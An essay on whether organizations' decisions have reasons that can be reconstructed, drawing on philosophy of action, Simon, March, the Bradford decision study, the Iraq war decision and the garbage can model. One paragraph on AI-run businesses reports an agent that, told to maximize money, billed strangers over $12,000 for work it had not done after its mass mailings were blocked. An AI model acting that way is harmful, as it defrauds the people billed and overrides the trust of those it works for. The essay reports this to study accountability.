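# Whether Organizational Decisions Have Reasons That Can Be Reconstructed

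## What could "the reason" for an organization's decision mean?

An organizational decision is a commitment to act that someone makes, at some time, on behalf of a firm, public agency, charity or other organized body. People usually explain such decisions by giving a reason. They say, for example, that the company closed the plant because orders had fallen, or that the ministry changed the rule because it had lost in court. Judges, auditors, journalists, historians and the people affected all ask for such reasons, but they may be hard to supply. Several of the main theories in organization theory, the academic study of how such bodies work, trace outcomes to timing, to long runs of small steps, or to the interaction of people who were each pursuing something else. Where one of those theories fits, there may be no single reason to find, and nobody may have chosen the outcome.

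Reconstruction is still possible in such cases. A reconstruction is an account of why an outcome came about, built afterwards from records, testimony or tests. How much it can recover depends first on what the person asking means by "reason".

### Motivating reason, justification and cause

Suppose a town library starts closing at six on Fridays instead of nine. The director made the change because she believed hardly anyone came in after six. Her figures came from a door counter that had missed about half the evening visitors since a cleaner knocked its sensor out of line. There was also a good argument for closing early that she never considered. The last bus leaves at half past six, and staff on the late shift had been walking home along an unlit road.

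Someone who asks why the library closes at six could get any of three answers. The director's motivating reason, the consideration she acted on, is that hardly anyone came in after six, which is false. The danger on the road is a justification, a consideration that counts in favour of an act whether or not it moved anyone. The crooked sensor is a cause, because it made a difference to what happened although nobody considered it. The evidence for each would be in a different place (the director's emails, the bus timetable and the maintenance log), so an investigator who has not settled which answer is wanted may search the wrong files.

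Philosophers make similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts, and from explanatory reasons, which may explain an action without doing either. Its main illustration is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates Othello, but the killing is explained by his belief in it, which is a fact about him and not about her. The library director is in a similar position. An earlier version of the entry used a collective example, a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may favour it, and may also be why the government acts. But ministers may want the tax wholly or partly because they own shares in a maker of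 low-sugar drinks.

The categories overlap, since a consideration that moves someone to act usually makes a difference to what happens. A person can recognize two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. In the encyclopedia's example, someone vacuums early in the morning, knowing both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but does it for only one of those reasons. In an influential 1963 argument, the philosopher Donald Davidson took such cases to support the view that motivating reasons are causes. Similarly, a memo in an organization's files may prove that the director knew of a consideration without proving that she acted on it.

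Justifications are easier to find, so they are weaker evidence about the past. A press officer could notice the bus timetable a year later and announce that early closing protects staff. That would be a real consideration in favour of the policy, but the public would learn nothing from it about why the hours changed. It also wouldn't settle whether the policy was right, because other considerations may count against it. For example, shift workers may have been able to use the library only on Friday evenings.

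### What the request takes for granted

Someone who asks for "the reason" for an organization's decision assumes that there was a decision, that someone made it, and that one consideration produced it. Small changes to the library's story show how each assumption can fail separately.

Suppose first that the library's Friday evening hours depended on two volunteers. One moved away in March and the other fell ill in April. The caretaker found the desk empty and started locking up at six, and by autumn a colleague had changed the sign to match. Each person acted for a reason, but nobody committed the library to shorter hours, so there was no decision and no decider. An investigator could still list the causes with some confidence.

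In another version, the library's board adopts a new timetable by merging two rival drafts item by item. The vote is in the minutes and the timetable binds the staff, so the board made a decision in the full sense. Yet no member wanted shorter Fridays. They were a by-product of a bargain about Saturdays, so a search for the member whose reason explains them would fail. One could reply that the board itself had the reason, but philosophers disagree about whether a group can have a reason of its own.

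The third assumption can fail even where one person decides alone and understands her own motives. The director might weigh the visitor figures, the heating bill and a complaint from staff, none of which would have been enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that talk of an agent's motivating reason is typically a simplification. Considerations often work only in combination. For example, having no time to vacuum later is a reason to do it now only if the house needs it today. People also act on two independent considerations at once, and they give some weight to opposing considerations that they end up overriding. "The reason" is then something the speaker has picked from a larger set.

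The organization theorist James March thought the expectation that a decision has a single reason was deeply held. NYU Stern's *The Technology of Foolishness* summarizes his argument that modern society holds certain "articles of faith" about action. One is that purposes exist before actions do, so that people start with goals, choose by them, and can adequately explain what they did only in terms of those goals. That belief has a formal counterpart in the standard theory of choice.

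### The textbook picture of choice

March's *Primer on Decision Making* (1994) describes rational procedures as following a logic of consequence, in which a choice depends on the answers to four questions. What actions are possible? What consequences might follow from each, and how likely are they? How much does the decision maker value those consequences? What rule does the decision maker use to choose among the actions?

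Economists usually fill in the last question with expected utility. If an option P leads to consequences x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and u(x) measures how much the chooser values x, then the value of the option is

V(P) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

and the rule is to take the option with the highest value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €20 with a gamble that has the same two outcomes but a two-thirds chance of the loss. For someone who values each euro equally the first gamble is worth €5 and the second nothing, so the first is the one to take.

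If organizations chose like this, an investigator who recovered the options, the probabilities, the values and the rule could derive the choice, then change one input at a time to see which of them had mattered. But the investigator would seldom find a single reason, because every consequence of every option enters the sum.

Another difficulty is that the theory can fit behaviour without describing anyone's thinking. If a chooser's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, some function V will represent them, whatever the chooser was thinking. The economist Milton Friedman defended models in which people behave "as if" they maximized utility, and according to the encyclopedia, anyone who uses those words concedes that people do not actually maximize it. A utility function fitted to a company's past acquisitions may therefore predict the next one quite well without revealing the managers'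 motives.

### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, who spent much of his career studying how people in organizations choose, thought economists were wrong to leave the process of reasoning out of their theories. In 1955 he proposed replacing the perfectly informed chooser of economics with one who has only the information and computing power that real organisms have, an idea he later named bounded rationality. His standard example was chess. A player who worked through every line to the end would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and exact calculation is probably impossible for everyday problems too. Simon received the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his research on decision-making within economic organizations. His lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), opened with Alfred Marshall's description of economics as a psychological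 science.

Simon replaced maximizing with what he called satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level, a threshold for what would be good enough, examines options as they turn up, and stops at the first that meets it. Suppose the library director has to save £8,000 a year. She first considers cutting newspaper subscriptions, which would save £3,000, then closing early on Fridays, which would save £9,000, and she stops there. A cheaper cleaning contract, third on the list, would have saved £12,000 with no loss of opening hours. Her motivating reason for closing early is that it saves enough. But the order of her search explains why she chose early closing rather than the cleaning contract. That order was a cause of the outcome, though she may never have thought about it.

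Simon's revision therefore gives an investigator two more things to recover, the threshold and the sequence of search. It still assumes a decider who has a goal, compares an option with it and commits to the result. Many economists have kept even more of the older picture, treating the boundedly rational chooser as a utility maximizer whose calculation includes the costs of searching and thinking.

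March described another departure from the textbook, which Managing Research Library's *decision making as rule following* summarizes. People in organizations often ask what kind of situation they face, what kind of person or organization they are, and what such a person or organization does in such a situation. Preferences in the usual sense and expected consequences don't directly enter into the decision. A clerk who refuses a late application because the rules set a deadline has a clear motivating reason, but it may be useless to ask the clerk what benefits refusing was expected to bring. Whoever wrote the rule may have had such benefits in mind, perhaps decades earlier. But here too, someone recognizes the situation and acts on the rule.

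### Outcomes that nobody intended as a whole

The more radical theories of organization cast doubt on whether anyone made the decision. They rely on a distinction between deliberate outcomes, which someone with authority intended beforehand, and emergent outcomes, which arise from many actions without anyone having intended the whole. If a library sets out to build the best local history collection in the county and does so, the collection is deliberate. If it ends up with the same books because successive librarians each accepted a few donations, the collection is emergent, even though each acceptance was a small deliberate act. Management scholars apply this idea to whole companies under the term "emergent strategy". The garbage can model, from the 1970s, goes further and treats decisions themselves as the product of which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice happen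 to meet.

The distinction now also applies to AI-run organizations, in which AI agents (programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions such as sending email or spending money) do most of the work and make most of the operating choices. By late 2026 firms had built small ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, describes a network of agents running three digital businesses while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. One business had more than doubled its monthly revenue, another's revenue was slightly lower than when it was bought, and the third was too new to judge. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested agents with less supervision by having models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each start five real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*,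 reports that each business had $1,000 and that the rules allowed no human help. All fifteen lost money, and together they made only twelve sales.

The people in charge of such a business remain answerable for what it does, and they need to know what to repair. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), one agent instructed to make as much money as possible billed strangers over $12,000 for work it had not done, after email providers blocked its mass mailings. An owner would want to know whether to change the instruction, the model or the access to invoicing. Sometimes there is no motive to find. Stanciuc recounts that during a routine website update at one of Skyfall's businesses, two agents passed the same task back and forth because neither took it on and one lacked the access to make the change. The loop was emergent but had an identifiable cause, and the system later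 added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) argues that accountability in agent collectives has to come from traces, the logs of what the agents did. Liu also warns against treating these collectives as human teams, since prompts, memory and permissions hold them together rather than motivation and trust.

Does it make sense to ask for "the reason" for an organization's decision when there may have been no decision, no decider and no single consideration? If not, what should a reconstruction aim at instead? These questions apply to organizations of people as much as to those run by agents. The answer to the first depends partly on how often organizations commit themselves to anything at a moment an observer could identify.

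## Do organizations make decisions at identifiable moments?

Researchers who study organizational decisions usually start from something an organization did, such as buying a computer or taking over another firm, and look back for the moment when somebody committed the organization to it. The management scholars Henry Mintzberg and James Waters criticized this method in *Does Decision Get in the Way?* (1990), arguing that "decision" is a construct that observers read into events because they expect a commitment behind every action. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues took the argument further in *Opening up Decision Making* (1995).

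Langley and colleagues begin with Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote an early classic on management. He observed in 1938 that most executive decisions leave no direct evidence, so outsiders have to infer them from results. Barnard assumed the decisions existed, but Langley and colleagues suggest that sometimes there is no decision to find, because people and organizations can act without first committing to it. A knee jerks when a doctor taps it, for example, and the law distinguishes planned killings from unplanned ones. If a library's caretaker simply started locking up at six, a researcher who began with the new sign on the door would look for whoever had decided to shorten the hours, and might well name someone even though nobody had made that decision.

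### Decisions without a date

An executive at General Motors, then the world's largest corporation, admitted to often not knowing when the company had made a decision. The executive could not remember a committee ever voting. Usually someone summed up a position that had been developing, and the others nodded or gave the terms on which they would agree. This is good evidence that decisions at General Motors were hard for insiders to date, but weaker evidence that there were none, since senior people who nod at a summary have arguably committed the company at that moment, even if nobody writes it down.

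The second case would go further than the first if it were true. According to a story that circulated in Europe, the top managers of another large car maker hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Langley and colleagues don't name the firm, and they allow that someone may have decided. But they also describe how a new model could appear without anyone deciding to introduce it. One person makes a speculative clay model, another works out what it would mean for the engineering, and thousands of small choices about bumpers, assembly lines and advertising follow. Policy scholars call this build-up decision accretion. The story shows that such a thing is conceivable and that people in business found it believable, but not that it happened.

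Their third example is hypothetical, but the situation it describes is probably the most common in practice. A company announces that it will build a factory, and a researcher traces the decision to a minute of a board meeting. The owner, who is also the president, had made up her mind six months earlier while visiting the site. She did make a decision, but the file gives the wrong date. The file may also mislead about what she committed the company to. Some managers may have understood the vote as a minor question of where to build, and others as a major move into a larger market.

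Written records capture some decisions better than others. The article's subtitle refers to a black stool that a father and daughter noticed in a furniture shop after trying every couch and chair without success. When they saw it, they decided to furnish a flat in black and white, and within an hour they had chosen a matching table, chairs, cutlery and rug. A researcher looking for a receipt for the stool would have found none, because the stool was out of stock.

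Bureaucracies have less of this problem, since their rules require someone to decide formally, and someone higher up to authorize the choice, before anybody acts. Langley and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer to study bureaucracies because decisions are easy to find there, and then describe all organizations as if they were bureaucracies. They propose starting with the issues in meeting agendas and files and following them forward to see which ever produce a decision. For example, managers at the chemical company du Pont rejected a structure of separate divisions three times before accepting it in 1921. A study of the 1921 decision alone could easily miss how much the earlier rejections contributed to it.

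### The replies

Richard Butler and Andrew Pettigrew replied to Mintzberg and Waters in the same journal. Butler argued that decisions are useful to study. Pettigrew, known for his long histories of companies, had more sympathy with their complaint and wanted researchers to study change over time and treat particular choices as part of it.

*The Concept of Decision* (Chia, 1994) objects that replacing "decision" with "action" or "change" leaves open what deciding is. On Chia's view, deciding consists of many tiny acts by which people divide up the flow of experience to make sense of it. People would then build large decisions out of these divisions. An investigator who accepts this view still has to explain why people divided experience where they did.

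A more practical reply is that people inside organizations believe in decisions and behave accordingly. *From Decision to Action in Organizations*, an article from the same year as Langley and colleagues', makes this reply, treating decisions as social representations, or shared ideas that shape how members understand events and what they do next. In the factory example, the board's minute may come six months after the owner made up her mind, but the builders may not start until it exists. The minute is then a cause of the factory being built, even though it is a poor guide to the owner's motivating reason. This seems the strongest ground for keeping the word "decision", but it doesn't support the assumption that every action follows from a commitment.

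### How common is each kind of process?

The largest body of evidence from this period comes from the University of Bradford, where David Hickson led a team that included Butler. Their main report was a 1986 book, *Top Decisions*. *Organizacion y decision* (Hickson, Butler and colleagues, 1991) describes their study of 150 major decisions in 30 British organizations, 17 private and 13 public, with 100 to more than 50,000 employees. The team asked each chief executive to suggest important decisions that involved more than one department, then picked five from each organization. For 144 of the decisions, they relied on interviews with senior people who had been closely involved. They examined the other six in depth over two to three years, following three as they unfolded and reconstructing three afterwards.

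The researchers had complete data for 136 cases and described each by ten features, including its delays, how much people trusted the information, how much room there was for negotiation and how high up the final authorization came. A statistical method that groups similar cases then produced three clusters of 53, 42 and 41 cases.

- Sporadic processes move in bursts, with long waits, information of uneven quality and a lot of informal argument. A nationalized firm went through one before buying a third of the shares in a large customer. Its staff prepared forecasts and proposals, then waited while oil companies and other interested parties reacted, and then prepared them again.
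- Fluid processes run steadily through committees and finish in months. One city council took little more than a month to agree to start a lottery to raise money.
- Constricted processes stay in a few hands and draw on information that people already have or can easily get. The head of an insurance company reorganized its records this way within a few months. No working party met, and the directors knew about the plan as individuals without ever approving it as a board.

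A decision's type depended more on its subject than on the kind of organization making it. None of the ten decisions about launching a new product was fluid, and only four of the twenty about reorganization were constricted. Complicated and contested matters tended to go through sporadic processes, and the team put the odds of predicting the type from complexity and politics at two to one. Ownership and industry also mattered. In private service firms, 24 per cent of the processes were sporadic, compared with 42 per cent in private manufacturing.

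These figures give some support to Butler's side of the dispute. If decisions were only labels that observers attach to events, it would be surprising that a decision's subject matter predicted its course. Cray, Mallory and colleagues (1988), in *Sporadic, Fluid and Constricted Processes*, expected the three types to hold in a wide range of settings because the organizations they studied were so varied.

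But the sample could not have answered Mintzberg and Waters, because the team found its cases by asking chief executives for decisions. Every case was one that somebody at the top already regarded as a decision. Executives were unlikely to mention a new model that grew out of a clay sketch, or a service that declined because nobody replaced the staff. So "a third sporadic" means a third of the major decisions executives remembered, and it can't be converted into a share of everything organizations do.

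The team's measure of time has a similar weakness. They counted from the first action anyone recalled to the authorized decision, so the end point was set by definition while the starting point relied on people's memory. In *How Long Does It Take To Make a Decision*, Hickson (1986) reported that processes lasted from a month to four years, usually about twelve months, and conceded that it is "virtually impossible to define" where they begin and end.

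The evidence has other gaps. About a third of the organizations the team approached did not take part, and the interviewers did not speak to middle managers, ordinary employees or unions, who might have traced some of the same outcomes to events further down the organization. Most accounts came from people who already knew the outcome, and people tend to remember events as more orderly than they were. Following cases as they happen avoids much of this problem but is expensive, which is presumably why the team did it for only three cases.

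### Does a deliberate procedure go with better results?

*Does Decision-Process Matter* (Dean and Sharfman, 1996) tested whether the way managers make decisions affects how well those decisions turn out, following 52 strategic decisions in 24 companies over time. Decisions tended to be more successful when managers gathered relevant information and relied on analysing it, which the paper calls procedural rationality. They tended to be less successful when managers engaged in political behaviour, such as using influence to serve a private interest. The study allowed for how favourable the business environment was and how well the company carried out the decision, since either could make a poor choice look good.

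Two other studies reached similar conclusions. Walter, Kellermanns and Lechner (2012) surveyed 103 alliances between technology firms and found that procedural rationality was important. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, drew on 356 decisions in medium to large organizations in the United States and Canada. About half of the decisions failed. Managers who set clear objectives, searched widely for options and involved key people did better than those who imposed a solution. Yet managers had used tactics prone to failure in two out of three cases.

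None of this evidence is experimental. A well-run company may analyse its choices carefully but succeed for other reasons. Managers may also remember a successful decision as more methodical than it was, though this is less of a problem when researchers follow decisions over time than when they rely on a single round of interviews. Still, the results make it harder to dismiss deliberation as merely for show. Because they concern decisions that researchers had already identified, they provide little evidence about how often organizations act without making a decision.

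### The decision to invade Iraq

Official inquiries face the same problem more acutely. *Crucial Trends and Issues in Strategic Decision Making* (Nutt and Wilson, 2010) compares research on decisions to the work of a board of inquiry after a disaster, which interprets an outcome as the result of a series of decisions. The people involved seldom saw these as separate choices at the time. The American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is a useful test because much of the record is public and witnesses still disagree about when the decision was made.

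Richard Haass, the State Department's director of policy planning in the months before the war, told Maclean's in *A tale of two Iraq wars* that he could not point to any meeting at which officials had formally presented and debated the decision. He said it "happened more than it was made", and that people in the government increasingly took it for granted when they talked. Taken alone, his account resembles the car maker's mystery on a much larger scale.

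In other recollections, however, Haass gives the decision an approximate date. In July 2002 he asked Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, whether she and President George W. Bush were sure they wanted a war. According to CBS News' *Haass*, she told him to save his breath because the president had already made up his mind. Haass was stunned because the invasion was still nine months away and no meeting had carefully set out the arguments for and against it. Pfiffner's *The Decision to Go to War with Iraq* quotes him as saying, "The president made a decision in the summer of 2002."

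Haass reports both that no meeting was held to make the decision and that someone made it. These reports are consistent, because a president can settle a question alone or with two or three advisers, and officials who were not in the room will then feel that the policy came from nowhere. The British insurance company reorganized its records without a board meeting, and nobody there doubted who was in charge. From his position, Haass can establish only that the government did not deliberate in the usual way. He repeated that criticism twenty years after the invasion in *Revisiting America's War of Choice in Iraq*, which described decision-making at the top as often informal and lacking in rigour.

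In a 2010 analysis for the National Security Archive, a private research group that publishes declassified documents, John Prados and Christopher Ames conclude that Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, made their real decision to invade Iraq privately and very early, and kept it from most of their officials. General Tommy Franks gave Bush a concept for an invasion on 28 December 2001, and by Franks's account, the work from then on was refining the plan and preparing the forces. The declassified files available in 2010 contained extensive military planning but no sign that senior officials had seriously considered an alternative to war. Pfiffner adds that in March 2002 Bush told Rice, in front of several senators, "we're taking him out", meaning Saddam Hussein.

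Official denials from these months are weak evidence. On 12 February 2002, Secretary of State Colin Powell told a Senate committee that the president had no invasion plan on his desk, five days after Franks had briefed Bush on one. The absence of documents is also hard to interpret, because a secret decision would leave few traces of debate, and so would a policy that nobody had debated. Sir Peter Ricketts, a senior British diplomat, later testified that he could not identify a particular point at which it became unmistakably clear that American policy had changed. He could have had this difficulty because the policy had drifted, or because Washington was hiding the change from its closest ally.

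The historian Melvyn Leffler dates the decision later. In *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), he argues that Bush pursued coercive diplomacy, threatening force in the hope that Iraq would give way, and had not settled on an invasion when the planning began. Some of the evidence fits this well. At the December 2001 briefing, Bush told his officials to stay optimistic that diplomacy and international pressure would disarm Iraq, but insisted on having other options. In September 2002 he took the matter to the United Nations, although Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that no new resolution was necessary. National Security Archive analysts interpret the diplomacy as a way of recruiting allies and justifying an attack, and the speeches and visits are consistent with both accounts.

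The accounts disagree partly about what Bush had committed himself to. He could have resolved in the spring of 2002 that Saddam must go, decided that summer to go to war unless Iraq capitulated, and still not have given an order until March 2003. Choosing between the accounts would require knowing whether Bush would have called off the invasion if Iraq had complied fully. Haass believed that Saddam could have prevented the war by being more forthcoming with weapons inspectors in early 2003, but he was unsure whether Washington and London would have accepted anything Saddam said.

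Prados and Ames also mention a possibility closer to Mintzberg and Waters, that leaders ordered contingency plans and then carried them out without considering whether to fight. Even then there would be a decider and a date. On 17 March 2003 Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq, and the land invasion began two days later. But there would be no occasion on which he had weighed going to war against not going. An investigator could then explain why the war began that week, but would not find the president's reason for preferring war to the alternatives.

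## How can timing alone produce a decision?

The outcome of a decision can depend on what else people were dealing with at the time, even when the decision has a clear date and decider. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) built a theory on this observation in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. They compared an occasion for choice, such as a budget meeting or a vacant post, to a garbage can into which people throw problems and solutions as they come up. Which problems and solutions end up together depends on which other cans are available, what people happen to be throwing out, and how soon somebody takes the can away. They also turned the idea into a computer simulation, in which a researcher can trace every decision back to its causes.

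### Organized anarchies and their four streams

The theory applies to what the paper calls organized anarchies, which are organizations, or situations within them, with three properties. Their preferences are problematic, meaning that members have vague or conflicting goals and often discover what they want by acting. Their technology is unclear, meaning that members don't understand well how the organization gets its results, so they rely on trial and error. Participation is fluid, meaning that people give a matter more time in some weeks than in others, and those who turn up to decide it keep changing.

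Cohen and colleagues drew heavily on seven studies of universities. Members of a university department may disagree about whether teaching or research matters more and have little idea which teaching methods work, and different people may attend each meeting. Cohen and colleagues suggest that almost any organization fits this description in part and some of the time, so they don't offer the theory as an account of everything organizations do.

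The garbage can model describes decisions as the result of four streams that flow more or less independently, whereas in the textbook sequence a problem leads to a search for solutions and then to a decision. Problems are whatever people inside or outside the organization want attended to, from pay to a family crisis. Solutions are somebody's product, and they often exist before anyone has a use for them. For example, a computer department with a new machine will look for work to run on it and may settle on the payroll. Participants come and go, depending largely on what else they have to do. The fourth stream consists of occasions when people expect the organization to produce something it can call a decision, because there is a contract to sign, a person to hire or money to spend. The decision depends on which problems, solutions and participants are present when such an occasion arises.

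### The rules of the simulation

The simulation divides time into periods and measures effort in units of energy. Each problem requires a certain amount of energy, and each participant has a certain amount to use in each period. The program represents solutions by a number between 0 and 1, the solution coefficient, rather than modeling them separately. It multiplies the energy people use by this coefficient to get the amount that has an effect. With a coefficient of 0.6, ten units of energy count as six.

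The rule for adding energy determines when the organization makes a choice. It does so in the first period t in which

c₁·E₁ + c₂·E₂ + … + cₜ·Eₜ ≥ Rₜ

Here Eₛ is the energy of the participants working on the choice in period s, cₛ is the solution coefficient in that period, and Rₜ is the total requirement of the problems attached to the choice in period t. The left side includes all the work people have put into the choice so far, while the right side includes only the problems attached to it now. A choice can therefore be made because people have worked on it for long enough, or because its problems have moved elsewhere.

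Two more rules determine where people and problems go. In each period, a participant works on at most one choice, the one open to them that was closest to completion at the end of the previous period. A problem also attaches to at most one choice, selected in the same way but without counting the problem's own requirement. In a real organization, a problem moves whenever the people who care about it raise it at a different meeting.

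Every run had 10 choices, 20 problems, 10 participants and 20 periods. One choice and two problems entered in each of the first ten periods. Together the participants had 5.5 units of energy per period, and the coefficient stayed at 0.6, so they had 66 effective units over the whole run.

Cohen and colleagues varied four features of the organization and gave each of them three settings:

- The energy that each problem required was 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units.
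- Problems had open access to every choice, hierarchical access, in which important problems could reach more choices, or specialized access, in which each problem could attach to only one.
- Participants' access to choices followed the same three patterns.
- Important participants had less energy than the others, the same amount or more.

These settings make 81 kinds of organization (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Each went through four combinations of arrival orders for choices and problems, making 324 runs. The twenty problems needed 22 units of energy at the lightest setting and 66 at the heaviest, which was exactly the amount available. Every organization therefore had enough energy in principle to solve all its problems.

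### Resolution, oversight and flight

The organization can make a choice in three ways. In a decision by resolution, people work on the problems attached to a choice until they have put in enough energy, and the choice solves them. In a decision by oversight, people make a new choice quickly while the problems are attached to other choices, so it solves nothing. In a decision by flight, problems hold up a choice until they leave for a more attractive one. The organization can then make the original choice, which solves none of them. When some problems left and the choice solved the rest, the paper counted the decision as resolution, which slightly exaggerates how common resolution was.

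A small invented case shows all three. Suppose the head and the administrator of a college department make its choices. Each has 2 units of energy a week and the coefficient is 0.5, so each contributes 1 effective unit. The department has two problems, crowded seminars and a quarrel about research time, and each requires 3 units. Both can attach to any choice except a printer lease, which is unrelated to them.

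In week 1 the department starts a search for a new lecturer. Both problems attach to the search, because colleagues hope the lecturer will teach some seminars and free other people for research. The search now requires 6 units and receives 2.

In week 2 the department begins planning next year's timetable. Leaving out a problem's own 3 units, the search is 1 unit short (6 − 3 − 2) and the timetable isn't short, so both problems move to the timetable. The head and the administrator move too, since the timetable is closer to completion for them. The search then has 2 units of past work and no problems, so the appointment goes through by flight in a week when nobody is working on it.

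The printer lease comes up in week 3. The two staff members turn to it because it has no problems attached, and they sign it while the problems are still attached to the timetable, so the lease is a decision by oversight. They return to the timetable in week 4 and finish it in week 5, as a decision by resolution.

| Week | Problems attached to | Staff working on | Effective energy spent, out of that required | Outcome |
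|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Search | Search 2 of 6 | None |
| 2 | Timetable | Timetable | Search 2 of 0; timetable 2 of 6 | Appointment by flight |
| 3 | Timetable | Printer lease | Timetable 2 of 6; lease 2 of 0 | Lease by oversight |
| 4 | Timetable | Timetable | Timetable 4 of 6 | None |
| 5 | Timetable | Timetable | Timetable 6 of 6 | Timetable by resolution |

Suppose timetable planning had opened in week 4 instead. By then the search would have had 4 units, from weeks 1 and 2. That is more than enough to deal with one of the problems, so neither problem would have left. The staff would have settled the timetable by oversight in week 4 and gone back to the search in week 5, completing it by resolution. With the same people, problems and rules, moving one opening date by two weeks changes whether the appointment or the timetable deals with the crowded seminars.

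Timing in the simulation can explain when the department makes an appointment and which problems the appointment solves, but not whom the department appoints, because the program contains no rival candidates or alternative timetables. In the paper's verbal theory, the content of the decision would come from whichever solution somebody was promoting at the time, but the simulation doesn't test this.

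### What the runs produced

Only 40 per cent of the choices that the simulated organizations made resolved problems. The figure was 26 per cent with open access, 37 per cent with hierarchical access and 58 per cent with specialized access, where each problem could attach to only one choice and so could not leave it for another. It fell to 4 per cent with open access and the middle setting for problem difficulty. On average, organizations made all but one of their ten choices but left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved.

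When problems were more difficult, choices generally took longer, participants switched between them more often, and the share of choices made by flight or oversight rose from 45 per cent at the lightest setting to 70 and 64 per cent at the other two. Participants and problems also tended to follow each other from choice to choice. In a real organization, people in that position would feel they were always discussing the same problems in different meetings without getting anywhere.

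Important problems were more likely to be solved, but important choices were less likely to solve any. In runs with hierarchical access, 25 per cent of unimportant problems that arrived late were solved, compared with 44 to 48 per cent of problems in the other groups. Where the organization had some form of hierarchy, flight and oversight accounted for 86 per cent of the important choices that arrived early, compared with 54 per cent of the unimportant ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this could be why important choices "often appear to just happen", as the decision to invade Iraq did to Richard Haass.

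### Explaining a choice made by flight

The college department's appointment of a lecturer went through because the crowded seminars had dropped out of the discussion about the post. Someone reading the minutes might think the department made the appointment to relieve the seminars, since the minutes for week 1 connect the two and the appointment came a week later. Relieving the seminars could still be a justification for the post if the lecturer ends up teaching some of them. The head and the administrator did have a motive for how they spent each week, which was to work on whatever was nearest to completion. They would have had the same motive if they had been looking for a gardener, so it doesn't explain why the department wanted a lecturer.

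The 1972 simulation contains a complete causal history even of a choice that settled none of the problems people had brought to it. On one setting, the program prints a full history of the process, about ninety pages long, which lists the state of each choice, where each participant was working, and where each problem was attached in every period. A reader can find which problems had been holding a choice up, when they left, and which other choice they went to. Running the program again with a different order of arrival shows whether the timing mattered.

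Few real organizations keep records like this. Minutes usually show what a committee decided and when, but not what else its members were thinking about or where a dropped complaint resurfaced. In the college example, the start of timetable planning allowed the appointment to go through, but an investigator who read only the appointment file would miss it.

The paper also suggests how people could credit a decision maker with an improvement that had other causes. It estimated how different kinds of American university would respond to a shortage of resources. For large, rich universities, the share of choices that resolved problems fell from 68 per cent to 21 per cent, then recovered to 65 per cent as the shortage continued. Cohen and colleagues expected magazine articles about how some president had guided such a university back to peace and progress. In the simulation, the recovery comes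 from changes in the organization's structure and in the demands on it, not from anything a president does. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates rest on many assumptions about how money affects a university, so they are better as an illustration of the mistake than as evidence of how common it is.

### Agents that move in lockstep

For almost thirty years, most people who cited the model accepted its simulation without checking it. Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran it and found that people and problems tend to move together, whereas the theory describes them as arriving separately and meeting by accident. They concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of “garbage can model” using multi agent simulator*, also found that with open access the participants, and occasionally the problems,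 move together.

The movement rules explain why. With open access, everyone compares the same choices using nearly the same numbers, so everyone goes to the same place, as when both problems and both members of staff left for the timetable at once in week 2 of the college example. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, accept the criticism and set out its consequences. Problems that leave a choice all leave together, so after a flight the organization can always make the choice immediately, possibly with no participants present. Because the model uses a single solution coefficient, it also has no separate solutions for anyone to meet.

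Johan Olsen, who co-wrote the 1972 paper, rejected the critics' plan for rescuing the theory as alien to the spirit of the work in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics* (2002). Fioretti and Lomi report that he also defended the movement rule by saying it conveys how members of an organization keep meeting the same problems without solving them. Fioretti and Lomi object that the 1972 paper presented this pattern as a result of the simulation, so it should not have been part of the design.

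The sociologist John Meyer offered a different defence, which Healy quotes at length in *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science Review*. Meyer thought the paper's lasting contribution was its imagery of problems and choices becoming separated, and that critics had attacked the simulation because they could not effectively attack the imagery. Many readers probably valued the paper for that reason. But this defence leaves the simulation's findings unsupported, since imagery can't show that 40 per cent of choices resolve problems or that specialized access helps.

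The criticism applies less to flight itself. In the college example, the search had no problems left in week 2, so the appointment would have gone through even if the administrator had stayed with the search. But both problems had to leave. If one had stayed, the search would have required 3 units, and it had only 2 without the administrator. With the administrator it would have had 3, and the department would have made the appointment by resolving the remaining problem.

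### Rebuilding the model

Fioretti and Lomi wrote a new version in which participants, problems, solutions and occasions for choice are all separate agents that move at random on a grid. When a participant, a solution and an occasion land on the same square without a problem, the organization decides by oversight. If a problem is there too, the organization solves it only when the participants have enough energy and the solution is good enough. Otherwise the participants remain stuck until an occasion for choice carries a problem away. Most runs lasted 200 steps, usually with 100 participants and 400 problems.

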